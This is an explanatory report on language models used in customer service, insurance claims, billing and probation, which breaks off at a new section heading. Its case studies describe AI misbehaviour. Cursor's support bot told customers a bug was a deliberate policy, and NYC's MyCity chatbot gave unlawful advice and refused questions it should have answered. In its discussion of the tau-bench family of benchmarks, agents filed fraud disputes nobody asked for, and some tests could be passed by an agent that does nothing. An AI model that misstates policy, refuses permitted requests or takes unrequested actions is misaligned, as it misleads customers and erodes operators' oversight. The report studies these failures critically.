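# Language models in customer service, billing, insurance claims and parole: documented failures and the case for human review

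## What do language models do in these decisions?

A language model is a computer program that has learned, from very large amounts of text, to produce text in reply to text. Today's chatbots run on language models, and so do most tools that summarise documents or draft letters. Companies and public bodies use them in customer service, billing, the review of health insurance claims, and parole and probation. Mistakes in this work can deprive people of money, medical care or liberty. Parole is the supervised release of a prisoner before the sentence ends, and probation is supervision in the community.

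Older software does similar work in the same offices, some of it by following fixed rules and some by computing statistical scores. People tend to call all of it "AI", and several of the cases that critics cite against language models did not involve one.

### How the answer comes out

A language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary, based on the text so far. The software picks one of the likely tokens, adds it to the text and runs the computation again. During training, the developer adjusts the billions of numbers inside the model until these probabilities fit real text, then adjusts them again to make the replies helpful.

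Generating text this way does not involve looking anything up. If a customer asks how long she has to claim a refund, the model may answer "90 days" because that is a likely continuation, whether or not the company has such a rule. The same process produces true and invented answers, and they sound the same. An invented answer is usually called a hallucination, though "fabricated answer" is plainer.

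Companies partly get around this with retrieval. The company cuts its policies and manuals into passages, and a second model converts each passage into a long list of numbers (an embedding), so that passages with similar meanings get similar lists. When a question comes in, the software converts it in the same way, finds the passages with the closest numbers, and gives the language model those passages along with the question. The probation service of England and Wales uses the search step by itself. *Artificial Intelligence in Probation*, a paper for the probation inspectorate by McClory-Tiarks, Paterson-Young and colleagues (2026), describes a search function that finds case notes close in meaning to an officer's query, even when the notes use different words or misspell them.

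Retrieval lowers the risk of a fabricated answer but does not remove it. The search can return an outdated policy, the wrong paragraph, or nothing useful, and the model may still write a fluent reply.

Tool access turns a chatbot into a customer-service agent. The developer gives the model a list of commands, such as "look up order" or "issue refund", and describes each one. The model then outputs a text request like "refund order 1182, $40". An ordinary program carries out the request and adds the result to the model's input for the next step. Because the model never accesses the account directly, the company can require human review through the ordinary program, for example by holding refunds above $50 until an employee approves them.

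### From answering to acting

Software can have more or less power over a case. From least to most:

1. It answers a question. Cursor, a code editor for programmers, had a support bot that replied to customers' emails as "Sam", as Fortune reported.
2. It summarises a file. Justice Transcribe, a tool for probation officers in England and Wales, turns recorded supervision meetings into transcripts and structured summaries, according to the Ministry of Justice's *AI Action Plan Explorer*.
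3. It drafts something for a person to send or sign. KFF's *Regulation of AI in Prior Authorization and Claims Review* (2026), a brief from a US health-policy research group, gives the example from billing: software listens to a doctor's appointment and writes the note, and AI tools can also assign the billing codes, including codes that pay more.
4. It recommends. When people on probation check in online, software compares their video with a photo on file and recommends whether to accept the match, and a practitioner verifies it. (This one is image matching, with no language model in it.)
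5. It decides. Health insurers often require prior authorization, an approval that the patient must have before treatment. One insurer described a model that either approves such a request automatically or sends it to a human, and is not meant to deny any. The description appears in the NAIC's *Health Insurance Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Survey Results*, a survey report from the National Association of Insurance Commissioners, the body of US state insurance regulators.
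6. It acts. A customer-service agent that issues the refund itself, with no employee in between, is the clearest case.

These steps are less distinct in practice. A summary can settle a case if nobody reads the full file, and a recommendation is in effect a decision if the person who receives it never rejects one.

In the NAIC survey, insurers rated their own systems on a cruder version of this scale. Of 84 companies, 54 reported that none of their algorithms ran without human intervention, 27 put the share between zero and 5 percent, one put it at 20 percent and two at 75 percent. These figures are self-reported, and they count each algorithm once, even though a single algorithm can handle a million claims. One respondent complained that the question was "very poorly worded" and asked whether to count decisions or their impact, which seems a fair complaint.

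### Which of the well-known cases involved a language model?

A fixed rule is an instruction that a person wrote down, such as "do not pay a claim for this test unless the diagnosis code is on the test's list." The same input always gives the same output, and anyone with access to the rule can read it.

A risk score comes from statistics. An analyst might use the records of past prisoners to work out how strongly characteristics such as age and earlier convictions were associated with reoffending, and give each characteristic a weight to match. The simplest score for a new person is a sum, w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + w₃x₃ and so on, where each x is a recorded characteristic and each w is its weight. Cut-off points turn the sum into "low" or "high". OASys, the assessment that probation officers in England and Wales have used since 2002, contains scores built on weights of this general kind. McClory-Tiarks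 and colleagues class it as actuarial rather than AI. They add that such tools need revalidation as patterns of offending change, because the old weights become less accurate.

The three kinds of system fail in different ways. A risk score can be badly wrong about a person, but it cannot make up a refund policy as a language model can. No one can print out the rule a language model followed to produce its answer.

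| Case | Field | Kind of system | Language model? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Air Canada's chatbot | Customer service | Unknown; the airline did not describe it | Unknown |
| Cursor's support bot | Customer service | Chatbot answering email | Very probably; model not named |
| nH Predict | Insurance claims | Statistical prediction of how long a patient will need care; full design not public | No sign of one |
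| PxDx | Insurance claims | Fixed rules that match codes, on the insurer's account | No |
| Louisiana's TIGER | Parole | Risk score | No |
| COMPAS | Courts and parole | Risk score with a proprietary formula | No |
| Justice Transcribe | Probation | Speech recognition plus automatic summaries | Very probably; model not named |

The chatbot in the Air Canada case, which articles about chatbot liability cite first, may not have used a language model. A passenger won damages after the chatbot misdescribed the airline's refund rules for bereavement fares. The Civil Resolution Tribunal's *Moffatt v. Air Canada* (2024) records that the airline gave no information about the nature of its chatbot. The conversation took place on 11 November 2022, a few weeks before OpenAI released ChatGPT, so it was quite possibly an older scripted chatbot. The tribunal did not need to know, because it held the airline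 responsible for everything on its website, whether it came from a static page or a chatbot.

PxDx is the system that the US insurer Cigna uses to check certain claims after treatment. Cigna (2023) described it as software that matches codes, "not artificial intelligence or an algorithm", and a later Cigna page calls it "simple sorting technology". The claim that it isn't an algorithm is hard to accept, because matching codes against a list fits the definition KFF quotes, a set of rules that someone applies to a dataset for some purpose. Cigna has a good case that it isn't artificial intelligence. Even ProPublica, whose reporting Cigna called biased and incomplete, says the insurer adopted the system more than a decade ago, well before the current kind of language model existed.

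The remaining four cases in the table involve no known language model, but they still bear on human review. The complaint in such cases is usually that nobody looked properly at the individual. That can happen whenever an employee approves machine outputs without reading the files, whether the outputs came from a code list or a chatbot. In an example from KFF, the US Department of Labor alleged that a large claims administrator had denied claims in bulk, with no individual judgment of medical necessity. The allegations did not necessarily involve AI, and the case ended in a settlement with a fund for patients.

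Evidence about risk scores is only a starting point for understanding language models, because the two present their results differently. A risk score is a bare number, and a reviewer knows that it leaves things out. A language model writes readable prose, often with reasons, which may lead people to check it more or less carefully.

### How many organisations use them?

The most commonly cited figure is that 84 percent of US health insurers use AI. KFF repeats this figure, which NAIC (2025), the insurance commissioners' own publication, announced on 20 May 2025. The NAIC staff report gives the count as 78 of 93 companies. Sixteen states ran the survey between November 2024 and January 2025. They required answers from insurers that did business in one of those states and had more than $250 million in premiums, and from others with a significant share of a market there. The figure therefore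 describes large insurers as they were nearly two years ago.

The commissioners' figure covers any "AI/ML", not language models specifically. Their definition includes generalized linear models, a statistical method decades older than today's language models, but excludes fixed scorecards and tables of points. A points table derived from an insurer's regression on past claims is therefore apparently excluded, even though the regression itself counts as AI. *2025 Health Artificial Intelligence (AI)/Machine Learning (ML) Survey Analysis* (Humphreys, 2025) gives a higher figure, 92 percent, because the Pennsylvania commissioner added the eight companies that were only planning or exploring AI/ML.

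The claim that 12 percent of insurers use AI to deny prior authorizations comes from the report's own summary, but it overstates current use. The survey question was whether a company uses, plans to use or is exploring AI for this. Nine of the 76 companies that sell individual policies said yes. Four of those had a system in production, and five were still at the research stage. For approvals, 52 of the 76 said yes, and 29 had a system in production. (These figures are not fully consistent with an overview question in the same survey, where only 18 companies reported any AI in production for prior authorization.) Insurers evidently prefer to use AI for approvals rather than denials. Still, a model that approves some requests and passes on the rest influences denials, because it selects which requests a person will consider denying.

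Fewer figures are available for billing. In the same survey, 27 of the 76 sellers of individual policies were using, planning or exploring AI to analyse the codes on hospital inpatient claims, and nine to negotiate prices with doctors outside their network. All nine said that the negotiation requires human intervention. KFF describes hospitals and clinicians adopting AI for coding and billing but does not say how many.

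The survey's closest figure for customer service is that 34 of 76 insurers used, planned to use or were exploring AI for online sales, quotes or shopping. Those uses are more about selling than support, and the figure excludes airlines, shops and software companies. Public bodies are also trying chatbots. The Ministry of Justice is piloting one called Fred in London, Norfolk and North Kent to tell people on probation about their appointments and licence conditions.

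Probation has the most recent figures and the fastest growth. Probation staff had used Justice Transcribe to summarise over 800,000 meetings by 2 June 2026, over 1.2 million by 29 July and over 1.5 million by 14 September, and more than 12,000 officers now have access to the tool. The Ministry of Justice's *Justice Transcribe Data* (2026) estimates that it had saved about 200,000 hours by the July date. The estimate multiplies 1.2 million meetings by an assumed ten minutes each, and the ministry labels it illustrative. These figures don't measure whether the summaries are accurate, and the ministry's transparency record for the tool is still pending. The meetings are for probation supervision, not parole hearings. McClory-Tiarks and colleagues wrote in July 2026 that AI use in probation was limited, which was true of the kinds of task involved, mostly searching, transcribing and summarising,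 despite the number of meetings.

### What can go wrong, and who might notice

Four kinds of error come up in all four fields.

The simplest failure is a false statement. Cursor's bot told customers about a login policy that did not exist. Anyone who has the company's real policy can catch this kind of error by comparing it with the bot's answer.

Software can also state a rule correctly but apply it wrongly. Suppose an insurer covers rehabilitation as long as the patient is improving. The system quotes that rule accurately but misreads the nurse's notes and concludes that the patient has stopped improving. A reviewer who checks only the rule will miss the error.

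An omitted fact is harder to notice than a false one. If the summary of a probation meeting leaves out that the man has just lost his flat, every sentence in it can still be true. Only someone who attended the meeting or checks the recording can tell that something is missing.

A language model can take a wrong action, such as sending a refund to the wrong account or canceling the wrong order. The harm may be done before anyone reads the model's output, so a person has to review the action before the model takes it.

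In insurance and parole, these errors lead to either a wrongful denial, which refuses something to a person who was entitled to it or could safely have had it, or a wrongful approval, which grants something the rules or facts did not support. In insurance, wrongful denials are more likely to come to light, because patients who lose coverage have good reason to complain, while people rarely complain about a payment in their own favour. In parole, wrongful approvals are usually easier to notice, because a release that ends in a new crime makes the news, while a prisoner who stays inside has no chance to show that release would have gone well.

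Human review and appeals are two of the three main ways institutions catch such errors. In human review, a person checks the machine's output before it takes effect and can change it. Its known weakness is automation bias, the tendency to accept the output without enough checking. One insurer in the NAIC survey listed, as a possible control, tools that monitor the timing of decisions for signs of this bias. An appeal happens after the decision, and only if the affected person asks for it. The reversal rate, which is the share of appeals that succeed, therefore covers only contested decisions and cannot be used as the error rate for all decisions.

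An error audit checks a sample of decisions, including approvals and decisions nobody objected to, to find how many were wrong. Humphreys counted 59 of 84 insurers that said they audit their AI models and 25 that said they do not. The survey did not cover whether those audits re-examine individual decisions, so even the 59 may not know how often their systems are wrong about a patient.

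## What has gone wrong when chatbots answer customers?

The best-documented chatbot failures are wrong statements about rules: an airline's refund policy, a software company's login policy, and a city's business regulations. Customers and reporters found these errors before the organisations running the chatbots did.

### Moffatt v. Air Canada

Jake Moffatt's grandmother died in Ontario on 11 November 2022. The same day, while booking a flight from Vancouver to Toronto on Air Canada's website, Moffatt asked its chatbot about bereavement fares, which are discounts for people travelling because of a death in the immediate family. The chatbot replied that anyone who had to travel immediately, or had already travelled, could apply for the reduced rate within 90 days of the ticket's issue by completing a refund form. The Civil Resolution Tribunal, which handles small claims in British Columbia,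 reproduced part of this reply in its decision.

The airline's policy did not let passengers claim the bereavement discount after completing their trip. The words "bereavement fares" in the chatbot's reply linked to the page with this policy, titled "Bereavement travel". Moffatt also phoned the airline that day, and an employee said the discounted fare would be about $380 each way. There was no evidence that the employee mentioned whether passengers could apply for the discount after travelling.

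Moffatt bought two one-way tickets at full price and applied for the discount on 17 November. Moffatt and the airline exchanged emails until February 2023, when Moffatt sent a screenshot of the chatbot's reply. Three days later an Air Canada representative admitted that the chatbot had used "misleading words", pointed to the link, and wrote that the airline had noted the issue so that it could update the chatbot. They still could not agree on a refund.

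Moffatt had no lawyer and did not name a legal theory. The tribunal treated the claim as one of negligent misrepresentation, which has five elements:

1. The company owed the customer a duty of care. The tribunal found that the relationship between a service provider and a consumer created one.
2. The statement was untrue, inaccurate or misleading. The policy page contradicted the chatbot's reply.
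3. The company made the statement negligently. Air Canada argued that the correct policy was on its website. The tribunal replied that the airline had not explained why that page was more trustworthy than the chatbot, or why customers should check one part of the site against another.
4. The customer reasonably relied on the statement. Moffatt had no reason to know that one part of the site was accurate and another was not.
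5. The reliance caused a loss. The tribunal accepted that Moffatt would not have flown at the last minute at full fare.

Air Canada also argued, without giving a reason, that it could not be liable for information from its agents, servants or representatives, including a chatbot. The tribunal said the airline was "in effect" suggesting that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions, and called this "a remarkable submission". The separate-entity wording is the tribunal's paraphrase, although many later accounts present it as the airline's own claim. The tribunal held that the chatbot was just part of the website.

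The award was C$650.88 in damages, the difference between what Moffatt paid and what two bereavement fares would have cost with taxes and charges. Interest and tribunal fees brought the total to C$812.02. (On the decision's own figures the damages should have been C$670.88. The tribunal added up the two tickets wrongly, and then one of the discounted fares, by C$10 each time and both times to Moffatt's cost.)

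### What the decision can support

A small-claims tribunal's decision binds no other court, and this tribunal had little evidence to work from. The airline, represented by an employee, did not file the part of its tariff that it relied on and offered no evidence of its own about the bereavement fare. Barry Sookman (2024), a Canadian technology lawyer, noted that Air Canada could have explained how it trained and tested the chatbot and argued that the answer was wrong but not negligent. The airline also did not appear to rely on any website terms disclaiming liability. Hedley (2024), in *Moffatt v. Air Canada, 2024 BCCRT 149*, a message to a mailing list on the law of obligations, called the ruling a low-level decision that analysed the problem "rather superficially".

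The decision leaves open whether the chatbot was a language model. An Air Canada spokesperson later said that the airline had developed it before generative AI became available, according to *Proving AI's misrepresentations*, an article in the Canadian Bar Association's *National Magazine*. If that is right, the best-known chatbot "hallucination" probably came from an incorrect or outdated script, because older chatbots usually return text that somebody wrote in advance.

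Some of the trade press has missed both points. PYMNTS's *Courts to Companies* (2026) describes the ruling as establishing that companies are liable for what their AI systems state. Moffatt applied an older principle to a chatbot. Sookman traces that principle through cases about ordinary programmed computers, including one from 1972 in which a US federal appeals court held the insurer State Farm to a policy renewal that its computer had generated.

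### Cursor's one-device rule

In April 2025, users of the code editor Cursor noticed that it logged them out when they switched computers, and they asked customer support why. Goldman (2025) reported in the Fortune article *A customer support AI went rogue* that an email from "Sam", the support bot, described the logouts as "expected behavior" under a new login policy. The email also described a limit of one device per subscription as "a core security feature", according to eWeek.

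A user posted the story on Hacker News and Reddit, and people reportedly cancelled their subscriptions. Michael Truell, a Cursor co-founder, then replied on Reddit. According to NDTV, he wrote that Cursor had no such policy, that customers could use it on several machines, and that the email was "an incorrect response from a front-line AI support bot". He apologised for the confusion. Fortune asked the company for comment and got no answer.

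Truell said that Cursor had recently changed how it secured login sessions and was investigating whether that change had caused the logouts. The users had therefore probably found a bug, which the bot told them was a policy. This seems worse than an ordinary wrong answer, because a customer who believes a fault is intentional has no reason to keep reporting it, and the engineers who could fix it may never hear of it.

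Cursor's real rule was also hard to find. In *2nd Computer on PRO license?*, an undated thread on Cursor's forum, someone who refers to "our team" tells a customer that simultaneous logins are limited but that the limit probably isn't "explicitly written anywhere". In another thread, *macOs with virtualized Fedora*, a user called v-machine was told that two or three computers are fine but that the system may flag simultaneous use as misuse. Neither thread proves what the policy was in April 2025. If the replies describe it correctly, the bot gave a stricter version of an unwritten limit, and retrieval would not have helped because there was no document to retrieve.

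The number of people who received the false explanation is not public. PYMNTS describes one developer, and a New York Times passage in the AI Incident Database, a public catalogue of such events, refers to "several customers". The documented harm is modest and consists of confusion, embarrassment for the company, and some cancellations by people who objected to a restriction that did not exist.

### New York City's MyCity chatbot

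New York City launched a chatbot in September 2023 to answer business owners' questions about city rules. City officials later described it to auditors as "generative AI", so its answers almost certainly came from a language model.

Reporters at The Markup and THE CITY tested New York City's AI chatbot in early 2024 by asking questions a business owner might ask. The Markup's *Mamdani to kill the NYC AI chatbot* (2026) lists some of the results. According to the chatbot's answers, shops could refuse cash, which a 2020 city law forbids, and employers could take a cut of their workers' tips. Its answers also suggested that landlords could turn away tenants who pay with Section 8 vouchers, a federal rent subsidy, and failed to give the correct minimum wage.

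The Markup's account names no business that acted on this advice, so the harm is possible but unproven. It would also have fallen mostly on people outside the conversation. Moffatt could produce a screenshot, but a tenant turned away by a landlord, or a waiter who lost part of his tips, would not know that the decision followed a chatbot's advice and would have no reason to complain about the chatbot.

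New York City left its chatbot running after the first story about it, and readers who tried it kept getting bad answers. The Markup's *Malfunctioning NYC AI Chatbot Still Active* (2024) reported that Mayor Eric Adams acknowledged the problems and promised to fix them. The city also added a warning to the site not to use the responses "as legal or professional advice". THE CITY (2024) described a recording in which an official told listeners to be judicious about introducing AI and to "expect some bumps". Julia Stoyanovich, a computer scientist at New York University, called the decision to keep the chatbot online "reckless and irresponsible", in remarks repeated in NYU Tandon's *NYC's AI chatbot was caught telling businesses to break the law*.

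The city improved some answers, but it also appeared to restrict what the chatbot would respond to. The New York City Comptroller's *Audit Report on the New York City Office of Technology and Innovation* (2025) describes a chatbot that often refused questions it should have answered. When auditors asked about business trash disposal, it replied that its knowledge covered only city government topics. It gave a detailed answer when they repeated the question.

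Small differences in wording had the same effect. A question about a summer camp for a "kid 5 year old" got no useful answer, but the same question with "5 year old kid" got a detailed one. Even "NYC" and "nyc" produced different results. The auditors noted that this could particularly disadvantage people with learning disabilities or those who speak English as a second language. The agency itself reviewed 48 questions that the chatbot should have handled and found that the chatbot had failed to answer 23, five of them about childcare.

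The audit found inaccurate answers as well as refusals, so it does not show that the city eliminated false answers by making the chatbot refuse more. But anyone who sets up such a system knows that reducing false answers can increase refusals, and an operator who counts only false statements will miss the refusals.

In January 2026 the new mayor, Zohran Mamdani, called the chatbot "functionally unusable" and listed it among possible savings, putting its cost at about half a million dollars. By 4 February, 22 months after the first story, the city had taken it down, with a notice that the "beta test has ended". According to the mayor's spokesperson, a member of Mamdani's transition team had read the reporting and suggested cutting the chatbot to save money.

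### Why a wrong answer matters when the chatbot had no authority

An organisation can often argue, correctly, that its chatbot had no authority to waive a fee or change a contract. An analysis on Mondaq, a site that carries law firms' articles, separates this question of authority from several others that remain open even when the organisation is right.

The tribunal in Moffatt compensated Moffatt for relying on a careless statement by the chatbot. It did not enforce the statement as a promise, so the chatbot did not need authority to change the fare rules. How reasonable it is to rely on an answer depends on the setting. Whatever the company calls it, a chatbot that greets a customer by name inside her account and gives her a payment deadline invites much more reliance than one that gives office hours on a public page.

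A chatbot's answer can also mislead customers in a way that laws against unfair or deceptive practices cover, even if it changes nobody's contract. Whether those laws apply to a chatbot's mistakes will vary from place to place. Sookman told National Magazine that the question was still open in Canada.

Chatbots can also fail to pass a customer's message to someone who can act on it. Suppose a bank customer types "that transfer was not mine", and the chatbot replies with general information about transfers. The reply may be accurate, but the fraud department has not been told, and a deadline for disputing the charge may be running. In a 2023 paper that imposed no new duties, the US Consumer Financial Protection Bureau listed failure to recognise a dispute and poor access to a person among the recurring risks of bank chatbots. Melanie Warrick, a Cursor customer, described a milder case to Goldman.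 She reported a persistent error, received the same canned reply several times, and stopped using the product. She thought the replies were "likely AI-generated", but nobody confirmed this.

Companies usually respond to these problems with a disclaimer. The Mondaq analysis treats a disclaimer as one fact among many, and a weak one if the chatbot answers consequential questions without qualification and the customer can hardly reach a person. The city offered the MyCity chatbot to business owners so that they could check the rules, but told them not to treat its answers as legal advice, which seems to rule out the use it was offered for.

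Companies have a serious argument that relying on a chatbot can be unreasonable. To win a claim for negligent misrepresentation, a customer must show that they reasonably relied on what they were told, and Sookman asked whether it is reasonable to rely on an AI system "when you know they can be unreliable". In 2022 Moffatt could plausibly say that nothing marked the chatbot as less reliable than the rest of the website. A customer in 2026 who has clicked through a warning is in a weaker position. But a company that argues this is telling a court that its customers should have known better than to believe its own support desk. The tribunal's point about double-checking would also still apply, because the company is better placed than the customer to find out whether the answer is true.

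When a company bought its chatbot from someone else, who ultimately pays is also unsettled. Lucia Dorian, of the law firm Pinsent Masons, expected courts to place the risk at first on the companies using the technology, particularly against consumers, with more complicated disputes where one firm develops a tool and others use it. In National Magazine, Canadian litigator Meghan Bridges raised the harder question of whether an AI developer owes any duty of care to a customer with whom it has no contract, which Canadian courts had not answered when she spoke. The answer may matter little to the customer, who can pursue the company she dealt with, but it determines whether that company can recover the money.

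### Did companies go back to people?

Stories of companies that replaced their support staff with AI and then reversed the decision circulate widely, but they call for caution. The usual example is Klarna, the Swedish payments company. In Goldman's article, Amiram Shachar, chief executive of the security firm Upwind, claims that Klarna made "an about-face" in February 2025 on replacing all its human agents, after complaints about its chatbot's hallucinations.

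This is an outsider's account, and it contains two separate claims, that Klarna changed its staffing policy and that fabricated answers were the reason. Even if its chatbot had invented nothing, a company might bring people back because customers disliked the chatbot or waited too long for help, or because the company had misjudged how much work would remain. The article quotes nobody from Klarna on either claim, so it is weak evidence that hallucinations drove the change.

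New York's case is better documented, because the mayor's office confirmed the decision and the mayor cited poor performance and cost. But the city directed visitors to its general website instead of replacing the chatbot with staff.

Cursor, by contrast, seems not to have been put off automated support by its public failure. In December 2025, eight months after the "Sam" emails, Truell told a conference that the company had built an internal AI help desk that handles 80 percent of its employees' support tickets (Nolan, 2025, *Cursor developed an internal AI help desk*). The figure is the company's own and covers only requests from staff, who are easier to serve than customers and can ask a colleague if the answer is wrong.

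### How common are such errors?

Case reports cannot show how often chatbots give customers wrong answers, because nobody has published how many people asked Air Canada's chatbot about bereavement fares, or how many emails "Sam" sent in April 2025. The reported cases are also unrepresentative, since most people who get a wrong answer about a refund probably believe it. Moffatt kept a screenshot and pursued a claim worth less than C$900 for over a year. Cursor's customers are programmers, who test software as part of their job and post about it when it breaks.

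A single report can also represent many errors or only a few. If Air Canada's chatbot used a script, every passenger who asked the same question may have received the same wrong reply until somebody changed it. A language model can answer the same question wrongly for one customer and correctly for the next, as the auditors saw with their trash question, so the operator may fail to reproduce an error that a customer reported accurately.

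MyCity is the only case here with figures, and the chatbot's operator and its critics interpret them differently. In July and August 2025, users asked the chatbot more than 2,200 questions and left 70 thumbs-up or thumbs-down ratings, 50 of them negative. The comptroller's office reported this as 71 percent dissatisfaction. The city's technology agency replied that negative feedback was around 2.25 percent of all responses, which is roughly the 50 negative ratings divided by the total number of questions. The agency's method treats every unrated response as satisfactory. The comptroller's figure covers only the 3 percent or so that were rated, and dissatisfied users may be more likely to leave a rating. Neither figure measures how often the chatbot's answers were wrong.

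The agency also claimed accuracy above 95 percent and almost no hallucinations. The auditors objected that it had divided by the number of prompts its system recorded, which was smaller than the number of questions people asked. Dividing by all questions, they put the August figures between 84.8 and 92.7 percent. These figures still depend on the agency's own judgment of which answers were right, and its accuracy rate left out responses it had labelled "Room for Improvement". Its August report recorded no inconsistent responses, although the auditors easily produced some.

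An audit of the chatbot's errors by someone who knows city law would have settled more than this dispute did. The agency gave the auditors a one-page 2023 summary of its testing before launch, which was too brief to show whether anyone had looked for wrong answers.

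## How often do customer-service agents get the task right?

Incident reports don't show how often agents make mistakes, so researchers test agents on tasks with known right answers. On the older tests, leading models now complete roughly 80 to 99 percent of tasks. On a newer test, where the agent has to work from about 700 internal bank documents, the best models complete about half. There is less evidence from real customers. In a large trial at Alibaba, AI help made chats slightly faster and better liked, but customers came back with the same problem just as often.

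### How tau-bench works

Many of the published figures come from tau-bench (also written τ-bench) and its successors. Sierra, a company that builds customer-service agents, launched tau-bench in June 2024. *τ³-Bench*, Sierra's announcement of the 2026 version, calls the benchmark the "de facto standard". That is a vendor's description of its own test, but many outside researchers do use it.

Each task has a database of fictional customers and orders, a written company policy, and a list of commands that the agent can use. A second language model plays the customer, following private instructions. An invented refund task shows how the parts fit together:

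1. The test software loads a database in which Ana has two flight bookings. The policy says that a passenger who falls ill can get a refund only if she bought insurance. Ana insured Friday's flight but not Sunday's.
2. The simulated Ana writes that she is ill and wants to cancel "my flight". Her instructions are to give the date only if the agent asks, and to refuse a voucher.
3. The agent asks for her customer number, looks up the account, finds both bookings and asks which one she means.
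4. She says Friday. The agent checks that booking against the policy and finds the insurance.
5. The agent tells her the amount, says that it will go back to her card, and asks her to confirm.
6. She agrees. The agent outputs the cancellation command, and an ordinary program changes the database.
7. The conversation ends, and the software compares the database with the one that the correct actions would have produced.

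If the agent also cancelled Sunday's flight or issued a voucher, it fails the whole task. On some tasks the software also checks that the agent's messages contain required text, such as the refund amount. It does not grade anything else the agent said.

The first version covered retail and airline customers. *τ²-Bench* (Barres and Dong, 2025) added telecom support, where the customer also has tools and the agent must guide the customer through using them. This is much harder than doing the work directly. *DuplexWorld* (2026), a later benchmark paper, reports that it lowers the agent's success rate by 18 to 25 percentage points.

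### Eight successes in a row

An agent that succeeds once may fail the next time, because the software picks each token partly at random and the simulated customer words things differently. Tau-bench therefore reports pass^k, the chance that an agent succeeds in all k of k attempts at the same task. (Coding tests often report pass@k, the chance that at least one of k attempts succeeds. That figure rises with k, while pass^k falls.)

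To estimate pass^k, the tester runs each task n times, with n at least as large as k, and counts the successes, c. The estimate for that task is

C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b things from a. It is the share of all possible groups of k attempts in which every attempt succeeded, and the tester averages it over all tasks. With three successes in four attempts, for example, there are six possible pairs of attempts and three contain only successes, so the estimate of pass^2 is 0.5. Squaring the success rate of 0.75 would give 0.56, and that shortcut comes out too high on average.

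If an agent has a 90 percent chance of success on every task, and attempts are independent, its chance of eight successes in a row is 0.9^8, or about 43 percent.

Real tasks vary in difficulty, so pass^8 is higher than it would be if all tasks were equally hard. If an agent always succeeds on half the tasks and succeeds 80 percent of the time on the other half, its average is 90 percent and its pass^8 is about 58 percent. If it always succeeds on nine tasks in ten and always fails on the tenth, its pass^8 is 90 percent. In 2024, OpenAI's GPT-4o succeeded on about 61 percent of retail tasks. Its pass^8 would have been about 2 percent if all the tasks were equally hard, but the measured figure was about 25 percent.

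When failures cluster in certain kinds of request, a company can send those requests to a person more easily than if failures occurred at random, but it first has to work out which kinds they are.

### Scores from 2024 to 2026

| Test | Date | Model | Average success | All k attempts succeed |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Airline | 2024 | GPT-4o | about 35% | – |
| Retail | 2024 | GPT-4o | about 61% | about 25% (k = 8) |
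| Telecom | 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 99.3% | – |
| Banking | March 2026 | GPT-5.2 | 25.5% | 9.3% (k = 4) |
| Banking | May 2026 | GPT-5.5 | 37.4% | 20.6% (k = 4) |
| Banking | Autumn 2026 | Qwen3.8 Max | 51.3% | – |

The 2024 figures are out of date. Sierra's *τ-knowledge*, a post from May 2026, reports that leading models routinely score above 80 percent on the airline, retail and telecom tests. The telecom figure in the table comes from *Tau2 Telecom* on LLM Stats, a site that collects scores, so it deserves less weight than an independently run test.

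The banking test is harder because the agent is no longer given the policy at the start. *τ-Knowledge* (Shi, Zytek and colleagues, 2026) has 97 tasks based on 698 documents about accounts, cards, fees and internal procedures. A typical task requires about 19 of the documents and nine or ten commands, some of which the agent can discover only by reading the documents. In one example, a customer who has lost a wallet asks the agent to freeze a card, but the agent has to cancel it because of the rules for that card and its recent transactions.

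Better search alone would not fix this. When Shi and colleagues gave the models exactly the documents they needed, the best score was still only about 40 percent, and the models often misapplied what they read. Sierra also found agents that completed the task and then did something extra without permission, such as filing a fraud dispute as well as replacing a card. A customer might find such an action harder to undo than a wrong answer.

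The latest scores come from Artificial Analysis' *τ³-Banking Benchmark*, an independent run of the same test. Qwen3.8 Max leads with 51.3 percent, followed by Grok 4.6 at 50.7 and Muse Spark 1.3 at 50.5. The three are effectively tied, since each of the 97 tasks is worth about one point. Some of the rise since May may come from differences in how Sierra and Artificial Analysis set up the test.

Phone calls are harder for agents. *τ-Voice* runs 278 of the retail, airline and telecom tasks as spoken calls, with accents, background noise and interruptions. Voice agents completed 26 to 38 percent of the tasks under these conditions, compared with about 85 percent for the best text agents. Sierra identified authentication as the main bottleneck. If the agent mishears one letter of a name or a confirmation code, the steps that follow fail. Voice models are improving quickly. Barres (2026), one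 of the benchmark's authors, wrote in May that they had closed most of the gap with text models that answer without a reasoning step, which score about 54 percent.

### Errors in the tests themselves

When a test task requests a refund that the policy forbids, the right response is to refuse. The correct final database is then the same as the starting one, so an agent that does nothing passes. *Establishing Best Practices for Building Rigorous Agentic Benchmarks* (2025) reports that a program that stops immediately scores 38 percent on the original airline tasks and 6 percent on retail. GPT-4o scored 35 percent on the airline tasks in 2024, slightly below the do-nothing program. That program also looks perfectly reliable, because its pass^k is 38 percent for every k.

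Other errors make agents look worse than they are. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) describes a customer who cancelled two reservations and asked what her other upcoming flights cost. The agent correctly added $402 and $306 to get $708. The answer key required the text "1628", so the software recorded a failure.

Sierra has since corrected many tasks, often based on an audit by Amazon. *MAD-OPD* (2026), a paper on training methods that uses the benchmark, counts more than 75 fixes to the airline and retail tasks. But *J-tau* (2026), which presents a Japanese version, says that the test still contains unsolvable tasks and that its way of combining scores overstates some models' performance. *Veritas* (2026) found 23 tasks in the second version on which an agent that does nothing still earns full marks. Writing correct tasks is evidently hard, since *τ-Emotion-Bench* (2026), a variant with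 upset customers, needed corrections to 101 of its 580 tasks before release.

In December 2025 the maintainers of Princeton's leaderboard, *TAU-bench Airline*, removed one agent's results because its worked examples included tasks from the test.

The simulated customers are a bigger worry than the answer keys because nobody can fix them one task at a time. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compares 451 people with 31 simulated customers on the same 165 tasks. The simulated customers gave more information up front and objected less when things went wrong. They also often rated the service more favourably than people did, so companies that use a language model to estimate customer satisfaction may overestimate it.

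Benchmark scores can be too high or too low. Seshadri, Cahyawijaya and colleagues (2026), in *Lost in Simulation*, ran retail tasks with participants in the United States, India, Kenya and Nigeria. Tests with simulated customers overestimated the agent's success on moderately difficult tasks and underestimated it on the hardest ones. Changing only the model that played the customer changed the success rate by up to nine points. The simulation was least accurate for speakers of African American Vernacular English and Indian English, so a company that relies on it will know least about how well its agent serves them.

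### A second test, and confidential data

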